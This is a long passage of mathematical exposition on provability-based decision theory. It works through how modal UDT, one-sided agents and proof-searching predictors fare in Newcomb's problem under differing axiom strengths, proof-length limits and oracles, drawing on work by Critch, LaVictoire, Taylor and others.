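Suppose the agent searches for proofs in PA+1 and the predictor searches in PA. A possible concern is that the agent could one-box because of a proof that the predictor cannot reproduce. The rule is p↔□_{PA+1}(p→□p), and in the numbered worlds a search in PA+1 ignores world 0.

At worlds 0 and 1 there is nothing to check, so the agent one-boxes at both. The box is full at world 1 because the agent one-boxes at world 0, so p→□p holds at world 1. The agent's search at world 2 depends only on world 1, so the agent one-boxes at world 2 too. The same reasoning applies at every higher world. Since p holds at all worlds, including world 0, PA proves that the agent one-boxes.

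If the agent searches in PA and the predictor in PA+1, the box is full at worlds 0 and 1 whatever the agent does. The agent one-boxes at world 0, so its search succeeds at world 1, and p again holds at every world. The agent receives $1,000,000 in both cases.

The predictor's axioms do matter for some other agents. The contrary player gets nothing from a predictor that uses PA, but gets $1,000,000 from one that uses PA+1.

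The prudent agent earns less when the predictor uses a stronger proof system. It one-boxes only if it also proves, in PA+1, that the box would be empty for the program `return 2`. When the predictor uses PA+1, this requires proving that PA+1 is consistent, since an inconsistent theory would prove that even `return 2` one-boxes. PA+1 can't prove its own consistency, so the prudent agent two-boxes. The box is empty, and the agent gets $1,000, while the one-sided agent gets $1,000,000.

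The remedy is to run the second search in a theory higher up the tower than the predictor's. Barasz and colleagues recommend something similar for PrudentBot, whose second search must use a stronger theory than its first. A much stronger theory lets PrudentBot cooperate with more programs without becoming exploitable.

### Why stronger axioms don't rescue modal UDT

When both programs searched in PA, any proof that modal UDT one-boxes would have given it a spurious reason to two-box. This argument doesn't seem to rule out one-boxing when the theories differ. If only the predictor's theory T proves that the agent one-boxes, the agent's theory S need not prove the spurious implication.

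Suppose T proves that modal UDT one-boxes. S can verify that proof, so S proves that the box is full and therefore that two-boxing yields $1,001,000. This time the proof isn't spurious. The agent finds it before looking for a proof that one-boxing yields $1,000,000, so it takes both boxes, and T has proved something false. So if S and T are sound, T doesn't prove that modal UDT one-boxes, and the box is empty. Modal UDT loses the million because of the ability to check the other program's proofs, the same ability that lets the one-sided agent win it.

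We can use the numbered worlds to work out what the agent does instead, though the calculations below are not published results. Suppose the agent searches in PA+ℓ and the predictor in PA+k, and that for each of the four payoffs the agent tests one-boxing before two-boxing. Worlds below ℓ then don't affect the agent's searches, and worlds below k don't affect the predictor's search. The next table gives one case where the agent has the stronger theory and one where the predictor does.

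| World | Action, agent in PA+1 | Box, predictor in PA | Action, agent in PA | Box, predictor in PA+2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | full | 1 | full |
| 1 | 1 | full | 2 | full |
| 2 | 2 | full | 2 | full |
| 3 | 2 | empty | 2 | empty |
| 4 | 1 | empty | 1 | empty |
| 5 and above | default | empty | default | empty |

The stronger agent's searches have nothing to check at worlds 0 and 1, so the first one succeeds and the agent one-boxes. At world 2 that search fails, but the agent finds a proof that two-boxing yields $1,001,000, and it two-boxes. The predictor responds one world later, so the box is empty from world 3 on. At world 3 the agent still has its proof and two-boxes, which makes the proved implication false there. At world 4 it instead finds a proof that one-boxing yields $1,000,000, so it one-boxes and gets nothing. From world 5 on, all eight searches fail.

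With the stronger predictor, the agent starts two-boxing at world 1. The predictor ignores worlds 0 and 1, so the box stays full through world 2. The agent two-boxes at world 2, the first world the predictor considers, so the box is empty from world 3 on. The rest is the same.

Other values of ℓ and k only lengthen the pattern. The agent one-boxes up to world ℓ, then two-boxes until one world after the last world where two-boxing would have paid $1,001,000. It one-boxes once more, and then it finds no more proofs and takes its default action, starting at world ℓ+4 if ℓ is at least k and at world k+3 otherwise. So for every finite ℓ and k, modal UDT ends up taking its default action and the box is empty, just as when both theories were PA.

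An agent that tests two-boxing first benefits slightly from a stronger theory. It got $0 when both theories were PA, but now gets $1,000 if ℓ > k and $0 otherwise. When ℓ > k, PA+ℓ proves that PA+k is consistent, which turns the earlier argument from Gödel's second theorem into a proof in PA+ℓ that the box is empty and that two-boxing yields $1,000.

The conclusion that the box is empty depended on T being sound, so it can fail for a predictor with a false axiom. Suppose the predictor searches in PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent, while modal UDT searches in PA and tests one-boxing first. The false axiom implies that all the agent's searches succeed, including the first, so the predictor's theory proves that the agent one-boxes, and the predictor fills the box. PA can verify this, so the agent proves that two-boxing yields $1,001,000 and collects that sum. The one-sided agent gets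 only $1,000,000 from the same predictor.

### Stronger predictors and LaVictoire's theorem

LaVictoire proved that no modal agent wins both the problem that rewards provably taking action 1 and its mirror image. The proof relies on PA being unable to prove its own consistency. If the predictors search in PA+100 instead, the consistency of PA is an axiom, so the proof no longer works as written.

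A comment under Jessica Taylor's post *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* concludes that some modal agent then wins both problems, by taking one action if its proof search succeeds and another if it fails. It also conjectures that with N actions and N such problems, some agent wins them all exactly when the predictors' theory is PA+(N−1) or stronger.

The numbered worlds lead to a different conclusion. If the predictors search in PA+M, every search succeeds at worlds 0 to M, so the outcome there is good in both problems whatever the agent does. An agent that knows its problem only through what it can prove about actions and outcomes can't tell the two problems apart at these worlds, so it takes the same action in both at world M. PA+M can prove only what holds at world M and above, so it can't prove that the agent takes action 1 in one problem and action 2 in the other.

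So the theorem holds for every M, and two actions are enough. Replacing "PA is consistent" with "PA+M is consistent", which PA+M can't prove, repairs the old proof. The comment's agent would need a search that succeeds in one problem and fails in the other early enough for the predictor to use the difference. The predictor's strength rules this out.

### An agent that climbs the tower

Ordinary modal UDT uses the same theory for every search. When it reaches its fifth search, the first four have failed, but PA can't prove that they have, so the agent can't use this fact. Escalating modal UDT runs the same searches in the same order but uses a stronger theory each time, with PA+n for the nth search. Each search can therefore use the consistency of all the theories the agent has already tried.

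The change helps in Fallenstein's example, where action 1 pays $10 unless PA proves that the agent doesn't take it, and ordinary modal UDT settles for the $5 from action 2. The escalating agent begins in PA+1, which proves that taking action 1 yields $10, so it gets $10. (Ordinary modal UDT with all its searches in PA+1 would also get $10.)

Patrick LaVictoire made a conjecture about how this agent fares against strong predictors. Let m be greater than the number of searches the agent makes, and let the payoff be a simple function of the agent's action and of which actions PA+m proves that it takes. The conjecture has two parts:

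- The predictor is correct, meaning that PA+m proves which action the agent takes.
- The agent takes the action that pays best when the predictor is correct.

Both parts sound reasonable. PA+100 has far stronger axioms than an agent with a handful of searches ever uses, so one would expect it to work out what the agent does. Taylor refuted each part with a short program. Here is the first, with the actions renamed 1 and 2:

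```
def U():
    if A() == 1:
        if provable_in_PA_plus_100("A() == 2"):
            return 10
        else:
            return 0
    else:
        return 5
```

Action 1 pays $10 if the predictor wrongly expects action 2, and nothing otherwise. Action 2 always pays $5. Let a stand for A()=1. The possible payoffs are $10, $5 and $0, and the agent tests action 1 first, so it starts by searching in PA+1 for a proof of

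a → □_{PA+100}¬a.

If the agent found a proof that action 1 yields $10, it would take action 1. Action 1 would then yield $10, so PA+100 would have proved, falsely, that the agent takes action 2. PA+100 is sound, so this first search fails. The second search is for a proof that action 2 yields $10, and the third is for a proof that action 1 yields $5. Neither payoff is possible, so these searches fail for the same reason as the search for $1,001,000 against a simulating predictor. The fourth search is for a proof that action 2 yields $5, which follows from the text of U(). The agent therefore takes action 2 and gets $5.

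Taylor shows that PA+100 can't prove this by considering a model of PA+100 in which PA+100 is inconsistent. The model satisfies all the axioms of PA+100 but contains an object that counts as the code of a proof of a contradiction. In this model, PA+100 proves everything, including that the agent takes action 2. PA can verify that proof, so the agent's first search succeeds and the agent takes action 1. Since the agent takes action 1 in a model of PA+100, PA+100 doesn't prove that the agent takes action 2, and the first part of the conjecture is false.

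In the numbered worlds, Taylor's model corresponds to world 100. The agent takes action 1 at every world up to 101 and action 2 from world 102 on, so PA+102 is the first theory in the tower that predicts its action. The agent itself uses no theory stronger than PA+4, but its action is hard to predict because the payoff refers to PA+100 and the agent's first search has to take this into account.

The second program exchanges two of the payoffs, which turns it into Fallenstein's example with PA+100 in place of PA:

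```
def U():
    if A() == 1:
        if provable_in_PA_plus_100("A() == 2"):
            return 0
        else:
            return 10
    else:
        return 5
```

As in the original, every agent that takes action 1 gets $10. But the escalating agent first looks in PA+1 for a proof of

a → ¬□_{PA+100}¬a.

The proof fails because PA+1 can't prove that PA+100 is consistent. At world 1 the agent's first search succeeds because it has nothing to check, so the agent takes action 1. But PA+100 is inconsistent at that world, so it proves that the agent takes action 2. The implication is therefore false at world 1, and PA+1 can't rule out that world. The next two searches fail as before, and the fourth again finds a proof that action 2 yields $5, so the agent takes action 2.

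This time the predictor is correct. The agent's actions at successive worlds are 1, 1, 2, 1 and then 2 forever, so PA+4 and every stronger theory in the tower prove that it takes action 2. With a correct predictor, action 2 pays $5 and action 1 would pay $10, so the second part of the conjecture is false. The program `return 1` would get the $10 without proving anything.

The escalating agent solves Fallenstein's original problem because its first search already uses a stronger theory than the one in the exception. It fails here because the exception uses an even stronger theory. Starting the search at PA+101 would solve this problem, but someone could then write the exception with PA+200.

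### The escalating agent in Newcomb's problem

Neither of Taylor's programs is Newcomb's problem, but the numbered worlds handle that case as well. The next calculation is not a published result. The agent makes the usual eight searches, from PA+1 to PA+8, and tests one-boxing first. Against a strict predictor in PA, it behaves as follows:

| World | First search to succeed | Action | Opaque box |
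|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | One-boxing yields $1,001,000 | 1 | full |
| 2 | Two-boxing yields $1,001,000 | 2 | full |
| 3 | Two-boxing yields $1,001,000 | 2 | empty |
| 4 | One-boxing yields $1,000,000 | 1 | empty |
| 5 | Two-boxing yields $1,000,000 | 2 | empty |
| 6 | One-boxing yields $1,000 | 1 | empty |
| 7 and above | Two-boxing yields $1,000 | 2 | empty |

The agent two-boxes and gets $1,000. Its sixth search succeeds, so it doesn't use its default action. That search uses PA+6, which rules out worlds 0 to 5. The box is full only at worlds 0 to 2, so PA+6 proves that the box is empty and that two-boxing yields $1,000.

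Against a predictor in PA+100, the box stays full much longer:

| World | First search to succeed | Action | Opaque box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | One-boxing yields $1,001,000 | 1 | full |
| 2 to 100 | Two-boxing yields $1,001,000 | 2 | full |
| 101 | Two-boxing yields $1,001,000 | 2 | empty |
| 102 | One-boxing yields $1,000,000 | 1 | empty |
| 103 and above | One-boxing yields $0 | 1 | empty |

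PA+6 can't rule out worlds 6 to 100, where the agent two-boxes and the box is full, so the sixth search fails. The seventh search is for a proof in PA+7 that one-boxing yields $0. Such a proof exists because, from world 7 on, the agent one-boxes only when the box is empty. The agent acts on this proof by taking the empty box, and gets nothing.

The payoff drops from $1,000 to $0 when the predictor's theory reaches PA+6, the theory in which the agent tests whether two-boxing yields $1,000. The agent can prove that the predictor fails to find a proof only if the predictor's theory is weaker than PA+6. The box is empty in both cases, because the general argument about modal UDT applies to searches in any sound theories.

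### A predictor that knows which searches fail

After the two counterexamples, Taylor suggests that a predictor using PA together with every true Π₁ sentence could always predict modal UDT. A Π₁ sentence states that every number passes some mechanical test, as in "no number encodes a proof of φ in PA+3". If one of the agent's searches fails, the statement that it fails is a true Π₁ sentence and therefore an axiom of this theory. If a search succeeds, PA can verify the proof. The theory therefore proves the result of every search, and with it the agent's action. No program could list these axioms, so this predictor is even more idealised than the others.

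Modal UDT gets the million against this predictor. (This is also a worked calculation.) The reasoning in the last paragraph can be carried out in PA, so PA proves that if the agent one-boxes, the box is full. So if the agent gets as far as searching for a proof that one-boxing yields $1,000,000, it will find one.

The agent does reach the proof that one-boxing yields $1,000,000. If it first found a proof that two-boxing yields $1,001,000, it would two-box and the box would have to be full. The predictor's theory would then have proved that the agent one-boxes, which is impossible because that would be false and all the theory's axioms are true. Any other proof that ended the search early would also require a sound theory to prove something false about the agent's action. So modal UDT one-boxes and the box is full, whichever action it tests first. The same holds for the escalating agent.

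## What changes when proof searches have a length limit

None of the agents and predictors so far could run on a computer, because their unlimited searches never end when there is no proof to find. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call agents of this kind "necessarily physically impossible" and study programs that give up after a fixed length:

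```
def provable(sentence, limit):
    for text in all_strings_up_to(limit):
        if is_proof(text, sentence):
            return True
    return False
```

A proof search with a length limit always ends, but it would take too long to run in practice. With an alphabet of 100 characters, there are 10¹⁰⁰ strings of 50 characters, and interesting proofs are much longer. Researchers therefore work out what these programs would do by proving theorems about them.

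A limit matters even for the simplest players. In an example from Critch and colleagues, a program searches for a proof that its opponent will defect, and the opponent always defects. The search fails with a limit of 10 characters, because the proof doesn't fit, and succeeds with a limit of a billion, or about 200,000 pages. Similarly, a strict predictor leaves the box empty for `return 1` with a limit of 10, but fills it with a limit of a billion. It leaves the box empty for `return 2` at every limit.

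### The cost of checking a proof

Let □ₖφ mean "φ has a PA proof of at most k symbols". The Löbian argument relies on the third derivability condition, □φ→□□φ, which holds because PA can verify any proof that exists. But the verification is itself a proof with a length of its own. If E(k) is the number of symbols that suffices to verify a proof of k symbols, the condition becomes

□ₖφ → □_{E(k)}□ₖφ.

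Andrew Critch proved that the strange Löbian behaviour persists when proof searches have a length limit, so it does not depend on infinite computing resources. In the blog post *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, he recalls that several people had expected limits to change how agents that reason about each other's proofs behave. One might expect two such programs to run out of space because E(k) is generally larger than k, so a program that finds a proof near its limit may be unable to verify, within the same limit, that the proof exists.

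### Löb's theorem with a limit

Critch (2019), in *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb’s Theorem*, considers a whole family of sentences p(k), one for each number k, and a computable limit f(k) on the length of proofs:

> Suppose PA proves that □_{f(k)}p(k)→p(k) holds for all k above some number. If f grows fast enough, there is a number k̂ such that PA proves p(k) for all k above k̂.

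The function f grows fast enough if, for every constant c, f(k) eventually exceeds E(c·log k), and PA can prove that it does. The logarithm appears because writing k takes about log k digits.

The proof follows the one for the original theorem but keeps track of lengths. Choose a second, much shorter limit g(k), equal to a large enough multiple of log k. The diagonal lemma supplies sentences B(k) that are equivalent to □_{g(k)}B(k)→p(k). We then reason in PA:

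1. Suppose B(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols. Verifying that proof takes at most E(g(k)) symbols. The proof and its verification together yield a proof of p(k), whose length is roughly g(k)+E(g(k)).
2. For large k, f(k) exceeds that length. So □_{f(k)}p(k) holds, and by the supposition of the theorem, so does p(k).
3. Steps 1 and 2 establish □_{g(k)}B(k)→p(k), which is equivalent to B(k). PA thus proves B(k) for all large k at once, in a single proof of some fixed length N.
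4. To get a proof of B(k) for one particular k, we only have to insert that number into the general result. This takes about N symbols plus a multiple of log k, which is less than g(k) once k is large. So □_{g(k)}B(k) holds, and by step 3, so does p(k).

PA only has to verify the proof of B(k), whose length is tiny compared with k. The worry about running out of space came from assuming that PA had to verify proofs as long as the limit allows.

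Critch's original argument assumed that E(k) is at most a constant multiple of k. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* drops this assumption for one concrete theory, PA with added names for the two actions. It proves that E can be bounded by a polynomial of degree 16, and it proves the theorem for f(k)=k in Lean, where a computer checks every step. With this bound, f has to outgrow every multiple of (log k)¹⁶. The choice f(k)=k still does, but even with all constants left out, k stays above (log₂ k)¹⁶ only once k passes about 3.5×10³². Verification may actually require far less than this bound allows.

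The theorem requires PA to prove the comparison between f and E, a condition that is easy to overlook. Step 2 uses the comparison inside PA and for all large k, so it isn't enough that f actually outgrows E(c·log k). Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, calls this requirement "internal domination" and reports that an AI model found a gap in the published proof of Critch's theorem in July 2026 while auditing a list of open problems, and that Critch then corrected the hypothesis.

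Stevens (2016) raised an earlier objection in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb’s Theorem*, pointing out that PA can't distinguish the ordinary numbers from certain larger structures that satisfy the same axioms but contain extra "numbers" greater than every ordinary one. If k̂ were one of these extra numbers, no program that anyone could build would reach it. But k̂ is an ordinary number, because it depends on N, the length of a proof that one could in principle write out. Stevens is right that a programmer can't work out from the theorem alone which limit to choose. Nobody has calculated k̂, and Levine lists finding an explicit value as an open problem.

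Critch's main application is FairBotₖ, the version of FairBot that searches only proofs of up to k symbols. Let p(k) be the sentence "FairBotₖ cooperates with a copy of itself". If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, FairBotₖ finds it and cooperates, so PA can prove □ₖp(k)→p(k) from the source code. The theorem with f(k)=k then shows that p(k) is provable for all large k. The proof of each such p(k) takes a fixed number of symbols plus a multiple of log k, so it fits within k symbols, and both copies find it and cooperate.

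### Limits for the agent and the predictor

The following adaptation to Newcomb's problem is a worked calculation, not a published result. Let the strict predictor search proofs of up to k symbols and the one-sided agent proofs of up to m symbols. The predictor follows the same rule as FairBotₖ, and the agent's rule is

p ↔ □ₘ(p→□ₖp).

As in the unlimited case, the agent gets $1,000,000 if it one-boxes and $1,000 if it two-boxes. Badly chosen limits can therefore reduce its payoff to $1,000, but no lower.

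The one-sided agent needs a step that FairBotₖ doesn't, because it searches for a proof of a sentence about the predictor's search. If there is a k-symbol proof that the agent one-boxes, the agent needs to verify that this proof exists, which may take E(k) symbols. So the obvious requirement is that m be somewhat larger than E(k), and then □ₖp→p follows as in the unlimited case.

This requirement is sufficient, but it is stricter than necessary. It would exclude an agent and a predictor with the same limit, although the Löbian proof is so short that both could handle it easily. Instead of k, we can use some smaller length j:

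1. □ⱼp → □_{E(j)}□ⱼp, because PA can verify a proof of j symbols.
2. □ⱼp → □ₘ(p→□ₖp), if j is at most k and m exceeds E(j) by a small margin.
3. □ₘ(p→□ₖp) → p, by the agent's rule.
4. □ⱼp → p, from lines 2 and 3.

Critch's theorem allows limits other than k itself, so it applies here with j in the role of f(k). The length j must be long enough for the Löbian argument, no longer than the predictor's limit, and short enough for the agent to verify a proof of that length. The minimum j depends on the number of digits in k and m, so it grows very slowly as the limits increase.

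If both programs have the same limit k, j can be the seventeenth root of k. With a degree-16 polynomial for E, verifying a proof of length j takes fewer than k symbols when k is large. The seventeenth root of k also eventually outgrows every power of log k. So for all large enough k, the agent one-boxes and gets $1,000,000.

To illustrate the conditions with invented numbers, suppose the Löbian proof takes a million symbols plus 1,000 for each digit in the two limits, verifying a proof takes 100 times its length, and no shorter proofs work.

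| Predictor's limit k | Agent's limit m | Length of Löbian proof | Length of its verification | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁹ | 10⁹ | 1,020,000 | 102,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 10⁹ | 1,111,000 | 111,100,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 10⁶ | 10⁹ | 1,017,000 | 101,700,000 | $1,000 |
| 10⁹ | 10⁵ | 1,016,000 | 101,600,000 | $1,000 |
| 10⁹ | 1 followed by a million zeros | 1,001,011,000 | 100,101,100,000 | $1,000 |

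In the second row, the agent can't verify proofs as long as the predictor's limit allows, but it doesn't need to. In the third row, the predictor stops searching shortly before reaching the end of the Löbian proof and leaves the box empty. One-boxing then doesn't yield the million, so the agent can't prove that it does, however long it searches. In the fourth row, the agent stops searching too early and two-boxes. The predictor searches much longer but can't find a proof that the agent one-boxes, because that is false.

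The last row shows that an agent can search too far for its own good. Its source code contains a limit with a million and one digits, and every proof about the agent has to mention that code. The predictor's limit of a billion symbols is no longer enough. (A programmer could avoid this by writing the limit in a shorter form, such as `10**1000000`.)

When the predictor's limit is much larger than the agent's, the agent can also get the million through the calculation that avoided Löb's theorem. In that calculation, if the agent's search succeeds, verifying the proof it found shows that the agent provably one-boxes. With limits, this works if k is somewhat larger than E(m) and the proof of p→□ₖp fits within the agent's limit. The agent then doesn't have to verify the Löbian proof.

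Limiting proof length doesn't make Löbian agreement any more favourable to a full box. The mirrored agent and the generous predictor satisfy the same equation as the original pair, with two-boxing in place of one-boxing, so under the same conditions the agent two-boxes and the predictor leaves the box empty.

### Proving that a search fails

The strict predictor and the one-sided agent rely only on successful searches, but other pairs need a proof that some search fails. PA can't prove that an unlimited search fails, but it can prove that a limited one does by checking every string up to the limit. However, that proof may be enormous.

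For example, suppose the contrary player one-boxes unless it finds a proof of at most k symbols that it one-boxes. PA is sound, so there is no such proof and the player one-boxes. A strict predictor with limit k therefore leaves the box empty. But PA can prove that the player one-boxes with a longer proof that checks every string of up to k symbols, so a predictor with a large enough limit fills the box. When the searches had no limit, the predictor needed the stronger theory PA+1 to fill it.

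It is only partly known how much longer such proofs must be. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* explains the basic case, which is the sentence "no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction". PA proves this sentence for each n. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the proof needs at least n^ε symbols for some positive ε, but it seems to be an open question whether about n symbols are enough.

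The answer affects what the one-sided agent gets from the generous predictor, which fills the box unless it proves two-boxing. Without limits, both searches fail and the agent gets $1,001,000. Critch and colleagues posed the same matchup, with equal limits, as an open problem about two programs in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The Lean paper reduces it to three cases, which translate into Newcomb's problem as follows:

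- The agent proves that one-boxing yields the million, one-boxes, and gets $1,000,000.
- The agent's search fails, but the predictor proves that the agent two-boxes. The box is empty and the agent gets $1,000.
- Both searches fail, and the agent gets $1,001,000 as before.

In either of the first two cases, a search with limit k succeeds only if the theory can prove, in about k symbols, that it has no proof of a contradiction of about that length. So nobody can tell which case holds without making progress on the open question.

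The prudent agent has the same problem even against the strict predictor. Before it one-boxes, it has to prove that the predictor's search about `return 2` fails. In the unlimited setting it could use PA+1 for this proof, but with length limits and a single theory, it can only search through longer proofs. If its limit is too low to reach the proof, it two-boxes and gets $1,000. The one-sided agent can still get the million, because it doesn't try to prove what `return 2` would get.

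## What happens when one side has stronger axioms and the other searches further

One program can have stronger axioms while its opponent searches longer for proofs, and each can then partly predict the other. Patrick LaVictoire worked out two such pairings for Newcomb's problem, and Modal UDT gets $1 million in one and only $1,000 in the other. The $1,000 case comes from an older puzzle about an agent that can find out too much.

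### The agent that simulates its predictor

Gary Drescher, a computer scientist, proposed a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent is more powerful than the predictor. The predictor relies on a general understanding of the agent's computing power and how it makes decisions, and can't run the agent's program. The agent runs UDT and can simulate the predictor in every detail.

The agent simulates the predictor and learns what is in the opaque box. It then treats the contents as fixed, whichever action it takes, so two-boxing pays $1,000 more. The predictor can infer, without simulating anything, that the agent will take both boxes whatever the opaque box contains. It therefore leaves that box empty, the agent's simulation correctly shows this, and the agent gets $1,000. An agent that couldn't simulate the predictor might have got $1 million.

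In *Example decision theory problem* (2011), Slepnev turned the puzzle into a pair of proof searches. The agent checks much longer proofs than the predictor does and takes the action for which it has proved the highest payoff. The predictor's one advantage is an axiom stating that the agent's proof system is consistent.

The predictor can then reason as follows. The agent has time to run the predictor, so it will find a proof that the opaque box contains some amount X. It will therefore prove that one-boxing yields X and two-boxing yields X + $1,000. It would one-box only if it also proved that one-boxing yields more than X + $1,000. Its system would then have proved two different payoffs for one-boxing, and hence that the agent doesn't one-box. But the system could also prove that the agent does one-box, by checking the agent's finished run. The predictor's extra axiom rules out this contradiction,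 so the predictor proves that the agent two-boxes and leaves the box empty.

### LaVictoire's lemma

LaVictoire's two cases use PA and ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC is much stronger. It can define the set of natural numbers and prove both that PA's axioms are true of that set and that the rules of logic preserve truth. So ZFC proves that PA is sound.

As before, p stands for A()=1 and □ for provability in PA. Suppose ZFC has a short proof that the program A() returns 1 or 2 within N steps. The lemma states that ZFC then also has a short proof of

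p ↔ □p.

In words, the agent one-boxes exactly when PA proves that it does. The two directions have different sources:

1. □p → p, because ZFC proves that whatever PA proves is true.
2. p → □p, because if A() returns 1, there is a complete record of its run, and PA can check the record step by step. The checked record is a PA proof of p.

A proof in ZFC only has to establish the general fact that any such record would give a PA proof, and then apply it to this program, so it doesn't have to include the record itself. The same argument works for two-boxing.

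"Short" here means about log N symbols, roughly what it takes to write down the number N. LaVictoire uses one letter for both the agent's running time and the length of the proofs it checks, but the two differ. An agent that goes through every string of up to L symbols, in an alphabet of 100 characters, runs for at least 100ᴸ steps. That number has more than L digits, so a proof containing all of them would be too long for the agent to check. The proof fits if the number is written as a power, which takes only a few more symbols than writing L.

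A comment under LaVictoire's post also corrects his estimate that the length of the PA proof is a constant multiple of N. The obvious proof describes the computer's whole memory after each step. After N steps the memory can hold about N symbols, so the proof would take at least about N² symbols. The commenter still expected the length to be polynomial in N. The correction doesn't affect the lemma, which puts no limit on the length of PA proofs.

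### When the agent has the stronger axioms

In case 1 the agent is modal UDT, and it searches ZFC proofs of up to L symbols. The predictor goes through all PA proofs until it finds one that the agent one-boxes or one that the agent two-boxes, then fills the box or leaves it empty accordingly. LaVictoire has it leave the box empty if it finds neither, but this never happens, because the agent always stops and PA can prove what it does by checking the record of its run. The predictor therefore always stops too, and neither program needs a halting oracle.

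The lemma gives ZFC a short proof that the box is full exactly when the agent one-boxes. One-boxing therefore yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing yields $1,000, just as with a simulating predictor. Depending on the order of its actions, the agent may first run up to three other tests. Each succeeds only if ZFC proves that the agent takes a particular action, and the agent then takes the other one. ZFC could also prove the agent's actual action from the record of its run, so ZFC would be inconsistent. If ZFC is consistent, these tests fail, and the agent finds the short proof that one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and one-boxes. PA proves from the record that the agent one-boxes, so the predictor fills the box.

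Consistency is enough here, unlike with unlimited searches, because the agent's search is finite and ZFC can verify its action in full.

### Why the long proof does no harm

With equal, unlimited proof systems, modal UDT lost the million because any proof that it one-boxes would have let it prove that two-boxing yields $1,001,000. In case 1, the predictor finds a proof that the agent one-boxes, but that proof records the agent's entire run. If the agent checks proofs of up to 1,000 symbols, the record has at least 10²⁰⁰⁰ symbols. The agent stops searching long before it could find such a proof and act on it.

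If ZFC is consistent, it has no proof of one-boxing that is sufficiently shorter than L. Given such a proof, the agent would find a proof that two-boxing yields $1,001,000 and take both boxes. That run could also be verified in ZFC, so ZFC would prove both that the agent one-boxes and that it two-boxes.

The agent also has to trust the predictor, in the sense that the agent's theory proves □p→p. If the agent searched in PA, this would hold only when PA already proved p, by Löb's theorem. ZFC proves □p→p for every p because it proves that PA is sound. The agent in Case 1 therefore gets the full box by relying on the predictor's accuracy, and doesn't need Löb's theorem as the one-sided agent does.

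The length limit matters more than the agent's trust in PA. Without the limit, the agent searches all ZFC proofs. ZFC still proves that PA is sound, but the agent can now verify any proof the predictor finds, so the general argument about two sound theories applies and the box is empty. The same agent gets the million with a limit of a trillion symbols and at most $1,000 with no limit.

The second variation keeps the limit but removes the trust. The agent searches PA proofs of up to L symbols, and the strict predictor searches all PA proofs, but only for one-boxing. PA has a short proof of p→□p, because only the other half of the lemma needed ZFC. So PA also has a short proof that one-boxing yields $1,000,000. The earlier tests fail because PA is sound, so the agent gets the million even though both programs use the same theory.

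LaVictoire's predictor stops at the first proof it finds about either action. To prove that one-boxing fills the box, the agent has to rule out the possibility that the predictor first finds a false proof that the agent two-boxes. The agent can do this in ZFC, which proves that PA is consistent, but not in PA, which can't prove its own consistency.

### When the agent has the longer search

Case 2 swaps the two searches. The predictor now searches ZFC for a proof of up to L symbols that the agent one-boxes, or one that it two-boxes, and leaves the box empty if it finds neither. The agent is modal UDT with an unlimited search in PA.

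This time the predictor is the program that always stops, so the lemma applies to it. Whatever the predictor does with the box can be proved in PA by checking the record of its run. A proof in ZFC can therefore take the two possibilities in turn.

1. Suppose the predictor fills the box. Then PA proves that the box is full, and so that two-boxing yields $1,001,000. The only test that could come first is whether one-boxing yields $1,001,000. With a full box, that would require PA to prove that the agent doesn't one-box, and the agent would respond by one-boxing. ZFC proves that PA is sound, so it rules this out. The agent two-boxes.
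2. Suppose the predictor leaves the box empty. Then PA proves that the box is empty, and so that two-boxing yields $1,000. A proof of any higher payoff would again make the agent do the opposite of what PA had proved about it. The agent two-boxes here too.

All of this has a short ZFC proof, which the predictor finds if L is large enough. The predictor then leaves the box empty, and the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000. Slepnev said the case looked much like his own from 2011. LaVictoire agreed and admitted that he had skipped the second half of the post he was quoting from.

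The agent in case 2 behaves like the two-boxer in the original debate, who takes the contents of the box as fixed. The next table compares LaVictoire's cases with some variations. All entries except modal UDT's payoffs in his two cases are worked calculations for the strict predictor.

| Agent searches | Predictor searches | Modal UDT gets | One-sided agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZFC up to L (case 1) | all of PA | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
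| PA up to L | all of PA | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| all of ZFC | all of PA | at most $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| all of PA (case 2) | ZFC up to L | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

The last entry on the right is the only one that needs the length-limited version of Löb's theorem. If the predictor finds a proof that the one-sided agent one-boxes, it fills the box. PA can verify this, so the agent's search succeeds and the agent one-boxes. ZFC can prove this implication, and for large L the theorem then guarantees a proof short enough for the predictor to find. The one-sided agent could simulate the predictor just as well as modal UDT can, but this does no harm because the agent never checks what two-boxing yields.

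### The same two cases with oracles

The finite searches make the cases realistic, but their length limits are messy to track. Jessica Taylor suggested a cleaner, infinite version, which LaVictoire wrote up. It removes the length limits and gives each side a different kind of oracle.

PA+Π₁, which Taylor had suggested for predicting modal UDT, is PA with every true Π₁ sentence added as an axiom. An ordinary halting oracle can tell whether a Π₁ sentence is true, because a program that searches for a counterexample runs forever exactly when there is none. PA+Π₁ therefore corresponds to reasoning in PA with a halting oracle. Deciding what PA+Π₁ proves takes a second-level oracle, which can tell whether programs that use an ordinary halting oracle halt. Here the second-level oracle replaces the longer search, and ZFC again supplies the stronger axioms.

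The lemma now covers any sentence φ built from Π₁ sentences with "and", "or" and "not". For every such φ, ZFC proves that φ is true exactly when PA+Π₁ proves it. If PA+Π₁ proves φ, then φ is true by soundness, as before. For the converse, φ can be written as a list of alternatives, each a conjunction of Π₁ sentences and negations of Π₁ sentences. If φ is true, then one of the alternatives is true, and its Π₁ parts are axioms of PA+Π₁. Each negated part states that some number fails a test, which PA can prove by exhibiting the number. So PA+Π₁ proves the alternative, and therefore φ.

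LaVictoire notes that ZFC is stronger than necessary. One could instead use PA together with axioms stating that PA is sound, after checking that this theory also proves PA+Π₁ sound, which is not hard. A proof in PA+Π₁ uses finitely many true Π₁ sentences, so PA alone proves that these sentences imply the conclusion. If PA is sound, this implication is true, and since the Π₁ sentences are true, the conclusion is too.

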